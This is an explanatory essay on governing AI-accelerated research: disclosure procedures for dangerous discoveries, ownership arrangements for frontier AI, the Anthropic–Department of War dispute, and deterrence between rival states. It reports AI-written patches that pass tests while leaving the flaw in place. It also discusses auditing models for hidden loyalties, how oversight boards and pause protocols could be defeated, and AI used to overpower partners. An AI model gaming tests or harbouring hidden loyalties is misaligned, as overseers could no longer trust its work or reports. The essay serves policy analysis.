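A government or company will sometimes make a dangerous discovery even if it chooses its projects carefully. It should agree beforehand on a procedure for handling such discoveries, since one that could make money or win a war will tempt its leaders to improvise.

1. **Restrict it.** Researchers report the discovery to a named official within a day, and only people who need the details can see them.
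2. **Have it reviewed.** Outside experts check whether it is real, how much it would cost to use and how soon others might find it.
3. **Warn those exposed.** They get enough information to protect themselves, but as little as possible about how to carry out the attack.
4. **Allow time for repair.** The reviewers set a deadline. They can extend it if the repair is making progress, or shorten it if someone starts using the attack.
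5. **Publish.** Publication is the default, so that other scientists can check the work. For a biological weapon, this might mean publishing the defence and leaving out the recipe permanently.

Security researchers already delay publishing some findings. A team at Google, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If research speeds up tenfold, a rival may well find the same flaw within those 90 days, but users may not install fixes any faster. The deadline should therefore depend on both how soon a rival is likely to find the flaw and how long users take to install the fix.

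Governments have an extra reason to keep software flaws secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and it can use unrepaired flaws to do so. It reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, until it lost control of a tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the repair, including some in British hospitals. A government should let someone other than its spies decide how long to keep a flaw secret.

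### Anthropic's cryptography results

In November 2026 Anthropic followed most of this procedure with mathematical results that its unreleased Claude models had found about lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day break much of the encryption in use today. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. One paper described a new quantum attack on "structured" lattices, the basis of two US encryption standards. The other three increased confidence in "unstructured" lattices, a slower alternative.

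The attack is alarming in theory but useless in practice. Cryptographers care about how fast the number of steps an attack takes grows as the mathematical structure gets larger. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps, where n is the size of the structure, and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size (n) | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,024 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,304 steps |

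The new attack is far slower at the smaller size and far faster at the larger one. Anthropic's attack scales in roughly this way, and the US standards keep n at 256. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. But the reviewers expect others to improve the attack. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they can, and design systems so they can quickly replace an encryption method that fails.

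The reviewers also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. This is a good request because such reports would help defenders choose which systems to adopt and would be of little use to attackers.

The review had some weaknesses. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group has 21 members serving in a personal capacity and no stated rules for choosing cases. An Anthropic employee announced its formation, though he said it was independent of the company. Rumours of a major break in encryption spread before publication, and outsiders could not tell whether to worry. A short public notice that a review was under way might have helped, although attackers would also have learned where to look.

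Two weeks was enough because nothing needed urgent repair. In a harder case, US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. It told them to remove several older methods but did not say that any had been broken. Naming several methods protects users while revealing less about where the weakness is.

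A day later, British officials confirmed that at least one discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers. They had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Without such channels, a country has to guess what to prepare for. Upgrading encryption doesn't protect messages that spies have already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*). This is a reason to warn people quickly, even if the method stays secret for years.

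### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic has also withheld a tool, its Mythos model. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to the model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access in October through three tiers.

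The model found flaws much faster than people could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, checking the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the model found nothing more.

Repairs lagged further behind. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The true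 number of repairs is therefore higher, but the uncounted ones don't help the volunteers who maintain open-source software and now have thousands of reports to deal with.

Some of those reports are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, didn't accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Of 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used.

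AI can't yet write the repairs reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without changing how the software behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. The results may understate what AI can do now, because the researchers gave the models incomplete or incorrect information in some trials and companies have since released stronger models. They still suggest that skilled engineers should check each repair.

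Restricting the model gives defenders a head start only until a rival releases something comparable, which may take a few months. If the number of unrepaired flaws keeps growing during that time, the holder should spend less computing power on finding flaws and more on testing repairs. It should also pay maintainers and send them reports at a rate they can handle. It should measure progress by how many users have installed each repair, because attackers can still exploit a fixed flaw in old copies of the software.

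### What happens to understanding and credit

Faster research can produce answers that nobody understands. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians value a solution mainly for what they learn by finding it, so solving the problem is only a proxy for understanding.

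Computers confirmed all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no person could read them all. This doesn't make the result less true, and people often use things they don't fully understand, as doctors did with general anaesthetics for more than a century. But a government or company that doesn't understand its results will find it harder to judge which ones are dangerous, and students may have fewer problems left to learn on. The government or company could set aside some computing power to find shorter proofs and simpler explanations, and ask specialists who did not work on a result to explain it back.

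Credit also becomes harder to assign. That September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported a complaint from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

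Both groups may have made the discovery independently, as scientists often do. But outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also sells scientists an AI research assistant while competing with them for discoveries. If scientists stop trusting that arrangement, they will stop sharing their best ideas with the AI, and research will slow down.

Before discussing an unpublished result with an AI, a scientist could file a hash of it with a university, just as the holder uses hashes to make its own records tamper-evident. In a dispute, the scientist could reveal the result and show that its hash matched, which would prove who had it first. This wouldn't prove that the holder had copied the result, so the holder should also let an independent panel examine its agents' instructions and search records.

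### Two American research programmes

Governments have begun to choose what AI should research. In a November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Trump told the US Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents into one research platform. He named six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. He gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges in these fields. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the scale of the work depends on how much Congress provides.

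These priorities favour industry, energy and national strength. Biotechnology could include vaccines and disease detection, but the six fields don't include AI safety or software repair. The order dealt with danger mainly through security measures, such as vetting users and protecting classified data. These measures keep a discovery from leaking but don't help officials decide whether to pursue it. The department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so the same platform could serve energy and weapons research.

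The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals from IFP, comes closer to differential technology development. IFP chose projects that companies are unlikely to take on by themselves and that could be finished or fully set up by 2030. The projects include automatically rewriting vulnerable open-source code, detecting new diseases from genetic material, repeating published studies to check their results, and building a database to help find new antibiotics. IFP also wants to change how governments fund research, since American scientists can wait up to 20 months for a grant.

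But the Launch Sequence is a set of proposals without a government's budget or computers. None of the 16 projects in its foreword is mainly about cheap energy or limiting surveillance. IFP also argues that the United States has the responsibility to shape AI's development, and the foreword includes no formal role for other countries in choosing the projects. People in Africa, to whom a malaria vaccine would matter most, might rank the projects differently.

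A government could run the Launch Sequence's neglected projects on the Genesis Mission's computers. It should then publish how much computing power each field receives, grouping secret work into broad categories, so that legislators can check whether the allocation matches the stated priorities. They would see a mismatch if, for example, software repair ranked near the top but received 1% of the chips.

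## Choose who should own and run the capability

Whoever owns the chips decides which research runs on them, even if a legislature has published different priorities. A company with the capability could keep it, accept regulation or hand it to the state. A government could run a laboratory itself, hire contractors or invite its allies to share one. These arrangements differ in who can stop dangerous research and who can stop the people in charge.

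### Five arrangements compared

The table compares the options for a country that already has the leading AI companies, as the United States does.

| Arrangement | Safety | Power concentration | Speed | Security | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private company | No domestic rival to fear, but owners want profits | High: only the government can restrain it | Fast | Weaker than a state's | Rivals must merge or fail |
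| Several competing companies | Hard for any of them to pause | Lowest: each can expose the others | Fast, with some duplicated work | Several targets for thieves | Exists now |
| Regulated company with public duties | Good if the regulator is competent | Moderate: company and state check each other | Slightly slower | Good if the state helps | Needs a new law |
| One national project | Can pause, unless its purpose is to beat a rival | Highest | Pools chips but adds bureaucracy | Best defences, most tempting target | Costly and open to legal challenge |
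| Joint project of several states | Can pause if no one else is close | Shared among governments | Slow to set up | Staff from many countries | Hardest |

A regulated company with public duties is privately owned, but the law requires it to serve some purpose besides profit. In 1962, the US Congress created one called the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares, the general public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

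Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that can compete in AI development, but they don't necessarily lead to a single project, as some people expect they will. If training a leading model cost $100 billion and the market for such models were worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and both make a profit.

### The case for one national project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case for a single American project. He expected the US government to take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027 or 2028, and thought it should. In his view, superintelligence will matter to national security as much as nuclear weapons do, and no country would let a start-up control those. A chief executive with superintelligence would face much weaker limits than a president, who answers to courts, Congress and voters, and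 commands through a chain that has handled nuclear weapons for decades.

Aschenbrenner also argued that only a state could protect the technology from Chinese spies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites the research organisation RAND's finding that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Finally, a single project could use part of the country's lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, while competing companies would each be afraid to stop.

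He thought the companies might join through contracts like those of aircraft and missile manufacturers, and didn't expect the government simply to confiscate them. He also wanted close allies to take part. The idea has some official support. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

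The security argument is persuasive, but a government can protect several companies without merging them. The chain-of-command argument is weaker because it assumes the person at the top will obey the courts and Congress. A leader who wanted to seize power would find a single project more useful than several independent companies.

### What a merger would remove

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against centralising AGI development. A merger would end the race between American companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow the companies down without merging them.

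A merger would also remove some benefits of competition. Companies look for flaws in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. They sell their best models to keep customers, which gives outsiders access to powerful AI. With a single project, few outsiders would have both the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its AI and a reason to look for one. A merger can therefore make AI development less hurried but also make the government that runs the project harder to restrain.

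Pooling American companies' chips in one project could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose the companies are nine months ahead and gain another three by pooling. If China responds by merging its own laboratories and gains four, the American lead falls to eight months. Even with a longer lead, pausing a project founded to beat China might be politically difficult.

Judging whether one project would be more secure than several requires similar guesses. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen each year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would attract more determined thieves, but theft would still be less likely than with three companies if the project's annual risk stayed below 27%. The loss might be worse, however, because the thief would get the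 combined work of all three companies.

The risk from misalignment also grows with the number of companies, since each one could lose control of a system. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because of the danger of concentrated power. But its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still favour merging the companies.

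Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One compromise it suggests is a central project that trains and tests the basic models, then lets private companies adapt and sell them. Another would let several companies continue separately but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. A third would limit the leader's advantage by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

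### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a central US AI project safer, but doesn't say whether the United States should centralise AI development. The list draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how many experts there were or which features they supported, so the list is not evidence of a consensus.

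| Feature | How it would work | How a government acting in bad faith could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Technical teams report at set times, after large increases in computing power, and when a model shows a listed ability | Ignore the reports or punish their authors |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can stop a training run; longer pauses need senior approval | Restart the run and remove the worker |
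| Board oversight | Civilian experts can block training or internal use | Appoint loyalists |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Dismiss the auditors or classify their findings |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for emergencies | Exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste |
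| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Cut its budget or refuse to sign a treaty |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits what AI may decide and how far it may speed up research | Raise the limits |

The reporting rules and pause protocols mainly guard against accidents, which the project's leaders would also want to avoid. Both would work well if the leaders wanted to hear bad news. The pause protocols resemble Toyota's practice of letting any production worker stop the line. The reporting rules draw on CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

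The board and the auditors depend much more on the government's good faith. Congress would give the board legal power to refuse permission, and the riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. The president could choose its members and the Senate confirm them, as they do for the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of those commissioners. Unless the courts protected the members of an AI board, a president could dismiss them too after an unwelcome vote.

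Verification research depends least on good faith. It needs less secrecy than the AI itself, so foreign scientists could take part and test the methods. The plan for automated research depends more on the good faith of whoever sets its limits. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that a thirtyfold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. A government in a hurry might speed up the research without hiring enough reviewers.

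The paper leaves the danger of concentrated power largely outside its scope, although the crisis office would plan for an internal coup. Most of the features would therefore do more to protect a well-meaning government from its own mistakes than to protect citizens from that government. They would also slow the project down, because its teams would have to show that a model was safe before continuing, and nobody yet knows how to do that for models far more capable than today's.

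### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks this is more likely to be adopted than a new international body, because it relies on existing property law and resembles the present situation. Rival countries could also gain from the companies' success, which might make them less inclined to sabotage it.

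All shares would have an equal claim on profits, but some would carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes, A, B and C, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, with Class C going to the founders and other key parties. The table adds hypothetical numbers of shares.

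| Class | Number of shares | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | 1 | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| B | 100 million | 10 | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.3% |

With these numbers, the Class C owners would have a third of the votes and almost none of the profits. Wide ownership therefore doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom would also consider limiting the shares any one country can hold, for example to 20%.

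People without savings would be left out unless a charity, pension fund or government bought shares for them. Bostrom replies that an American national project would exclude even more people, since 95.8% of the world's population lives elsewhere. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). His estimates are about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a national project in which every American has an equal stake.

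That comparison treats a citizen's vote and an investor's share as the same kind of influence. An American with no savings can vote, while the richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth. Bostrom's model looks fairer to a middle-class investor in Brazil than to someone in Ohio who can't afford shares.

Bostrom suggests reassuring foreign investors by putting some data centres abroad and giving several countries cryptographic keys. If nine countries had keys and the computers needed approval from at least four to keep running, any six countries could stop the computers by withholding approval. This would make it harder for the host government to seize the company, but it could also hinder a justified takeover, for example if the company's executives were planning a coup. Wealthy shareholders might also oppose safety rules that reduced their profits.

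Bostrom expects China to continue its own AI projects even if it could buy shares in American ones. He hopes only that investing would make China somewhat less desperate to win.

### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent for joint ownership by governments. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Members invested money and paid to use the network, and in return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

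Votes depended on expected use, so the United States began with about 60% of them, and the rules kept its share above half. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning some European support. For some of these, the threshold fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so they could help the United States override a European veto.

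The arrangement was quick to set up. The founding agreements took two years, the first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969. To get favourable terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate later, and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the United States' votes at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

The founders left developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because the United States expected them to demand one vote per country. The Soviet Union stayed out and later built a smaller system. An AI project that followed this example might win support from America's allies but would do little to reassure China or Nigeria.

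American allies would have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites, because American companies depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. But AI has much greater military value, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. A project whose research had sped up tenfold would also lose far more progress during a 60-day deadlock.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on enforcement. No member could have used Intelsat's satellites to overpower the others, but the country hosting an AI project might be able to use the AI to overpower its partners. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A country in that position could ignore its partners' votes.

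MacAskill addresses this danger in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which adapts the Intelsat model. He thinks most of the benefit of a joint project would come from a monopoly on AGI development and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the members would share control of the chips and model weights. Physical control would matter more than the exact percentage, because the other members could do little to enforce a vote if every data centre were in Texas.

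### Company structures under pressure

AI companies have tried to limit their owners' control and profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

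OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The profit-making part became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, and its safety committee could stop the release of a model. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

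The nonprofit's control probably survived because state officials had the power to object. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so the nonprofit had formal power but little independence. The reversal of Altman's dismissal in 2023 had already shown that a board with formal power could still fail to enforce its decisions.

Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Directors chosen by the trustees have less reason to put profit first than directors chosen by investors.

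A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Trustees may sometimes have good reasons to let a company drop a commitment, but outsiders can't count on them to make it keep its promises.

In both companies, some of the people the structure is meant to restrain can help rewrite it. A government could therefore require a regulator to approve any change that weakens it. A vote to change the independent body's powers shortly before a major product release would be a warning sign.

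### What a government can compel

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, tested how far a company can limit what a government does with its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January ordered the department to demand "any lawful use" of the AI it bought. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company refused.

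The government went far beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

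Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's action unlawful retaliation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

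A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. That law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it stops working when needed. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

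The same judges had refused to suspend the label in April, describing the harm to Anthropic as financial and "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them later called the technology "a fundamental black box". An army has good reason to worry about that, but it would have the same problem with any other company's model.

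The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception rather than at a supplier that openly states its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

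Even if the government ultimately won, that would not establish that it can force a company to supply AI without restrictions. The department excluded Anthropic and could buy from its competitors. If one company were years ahead, the government would have no good substitute and would be more likely to try to take control.

The Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts, might give it a way to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might also use the act to direct computing power away from private laboratories, which could amount to nationalising AI development without buying any companies. Whether the act allows this is disputed. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

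### Moving from one arrangement to another

Suppose a legislature decides that a private company's AI should become a national or joint project. Its leaders could move the capability in this order:

1. **Settle the terms.** The legislature decides what will move, how much to pay the owners and how the decision could be reversed.
2. **Set up the new oversight first.** The board and auditors start work before the new managers receive anything.
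3. **Stop training and make an inventory.** Both sides list every copy of the weights, every chip and everyone with access.
4. **Check the models.** Independent auditors look for hidden loyalties and compare each copy with its recorded hash.
5. **Transfer control in stages.** Security and safety testing move first, followed by training. The old safeguards stay in force until the new ones work.
6. **Remove the old owner's access.** Inspectors confirm that the company has destroyed its remaining copies and that its executives' keys no longer work.

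The handover could be more dangerous than either the old or the new arrangement. Two groups of managers may temporarily have access, with neither clearly responsible for security. Experienced staff may resign. A rival that expects the new project to be unbeatable once it is running has a reason to steal or sabotage the models before then. Whoever manages the transfer may also be tempted to write permanent rules in their own favour.

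A long transition would make these risks worse. The Department of War allowed up to 180 days just to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. COMSAT's management of Intelsat didn't fully end until 1979, six years after the permanent agreements took effect. If research were moving much faster, a temporary manager could become impossible to remove long before such a transition ended.

Intelsat's members could trust the American promise to share power later partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AI might grow instead, and a country that promised to give up its majority in five years might no longer need its partners by then. The partners should therefore receive something they can use from the start, such as data centres on their own territory or keys needed for each large training run. If the leading country keeps putting off handing over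 those keys while it continues training, the partners should assume it doesn't intend to share control.

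## Deal with rival states

A rival state that fears the holder's lead could, for example, steal the technology, cut off supplies or wreck the data centres while it still can. Even if the holder intends no harm, its rivals have to plan for what it will be able to do in a year or two, perhaps under different leaders.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Rivals would most fear a decisive strategic advantage, because a state that had one could impose its will on them. Nuclear weapons make such an advantage hard to achieve. A government with missiles on hidden submarines can destroy an attacker's cities even if its own computers are years out of date. To overcome that threat, the attacker would need a way to find the submarines, shoot down the missiles or disable the systems that launch them.

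Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage over its rivals. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of perhaps two or three decades in military technology quickly won a lopsided victory over Iraq. If AI made research ten times faster, two or three decades of progress would take two or three years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and factories would still have to build whatever the AI designed.

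Nobody knows how large a lead must be to be decisive. A rival can't wait to find out, because once the lead is decisive, the rival can no longer resist.

### Why a promise may not be enough

If the holder promises never to threaten its rival, the promise is easy to believe while the rival can still hit back. But the rival knows from the start that in two years the holder might be able to break the promise without consequences. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in 1995 that it can cause war between governments that would both prefer peace, because the side that expects to grow weaker fights while it still has a chance. Even a sincere promise doesn't solve the problem, because the president who made it can lose an election, or a government can take over the company that made it.

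In a simple example, a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the holder will dominate it, which would cause it 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 40. Sabotage would provoke retaliation that causes 15 units of harm, and it has a 60% chance of stopping the project. If it fails, the rival still faces the 40% chance of domination, so the expected harm from sabotage is 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 31.

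Safeguards that the rival can check would cut the chance of domination to 10%. A promise alone would do the same if the holder kept it, but the rival thinks the holder is equally likely to break it, so the rival would still put the chance at 25%.

| What the holder offers | Chance of domination | Cost of waiting | Cost of sabotage | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40 | 31 | Sabotage |
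| A bare promise | 25% | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| Safeguards the rival can check | 10% | 10 | 19 | Waiting |
| Trade worth 10, which an attack would end | 40% | 40 | 41 | Waiting, barely |

With these numbers and no trade at stake, sabotage is the rival's better option whenever the chance of domination is above 25%. Better security raises that threshold. If sabotage had a 30% chance of success, the rival would attack only if it put the chance of domination above 50%. But a rival that sees the holder strengthening its defences may attack before they are finished.

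No government would have figures this precise, but the example shows why speeches achieve little. An assurance is credible if breaking it would be slow, visible or expensive, for example because foreign inspectors work on site or another country holds some of the keys needed for training. A rival that mainly fears an accident needs evidence that the holder can control its AI, which promises of goodwill don't provide.

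A rival that falls behind may not attack. During the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union built its own instead of attacking. But Soviet leaders could expect to catch up, while a rival doing research at a tenth of the AI holder's pace could not.

### Secrecy, speed, sharing and limits

Keeping a lead secret protects the holder from attack only while the secret lasts, and secrets of this size rarely last. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise, because Soviet spies had already reported on it. A rival that uncovers a hidden lead will wonder what else the holder is hiding, and the holder can't offer assurances about a capability it denies having. A company that hides its lead from its own government also gives up that government's protection. Hacking attempts aimed at the one team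 that knows about a new model would suggest that the secret has already leaked.

Another strategy is to press on to a decisive advantage before negotiating. This appeals to people who think an authoritarian rival would use the same technology to entrench itself. But it leaves less time for safety work and gives the rival a strong reason to strike early. It also fails Karnofsky's test of whether a plan's author could announce it and still expect cooperation. If it succeeded, no foreign power could restrain the winner, and the winner's own citizens might not be able to either.

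The holder could instead offer the rival a share of the benefits and control. A rival that receives benefits has something to lose by attacking, but it depends on the holder's goodwill to keep receiving them. A share of control, such as shared keys to a jointly owned project, protects the rival better. However, sharing could strengthen an authoritarian government against its own people, or give a careless one access to dangerous systems. The holder might therefore share medicines and a veto over the largest training runs, but not the model weights.

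Finally, both sides could accept the same limits on how fast or how far they develop AI. GovAI wants agreements that would let states slow down without fear of falling behind, and wants governments to work out beforehand how to verify compliance. The holder would give up more than its rival because it has the lead. Either side would gain a lot by cheating, and a state outside the agreement could overtake those in it.

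### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described another possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to build AI that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes on its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

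*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence, along with some forms of cooperation, over a race. Mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas in a race each side tries to speed itself up and slow the other.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest about when to act. A missile launch is hard to mistake, and a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after one. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, on evidence that someone else's research is about to become dangerous. That evidence may be very poor, because the same chips can serve customers by day and run AI researchers at night, and satellites can't detect a better algorithm. If a rival took two months to confirm its suspicions and agree on a response, a holder working at ten times the old pace would make progress that used to take 20 months.

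False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. If 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects were dangerous, and a spy agency flagged 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, it would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

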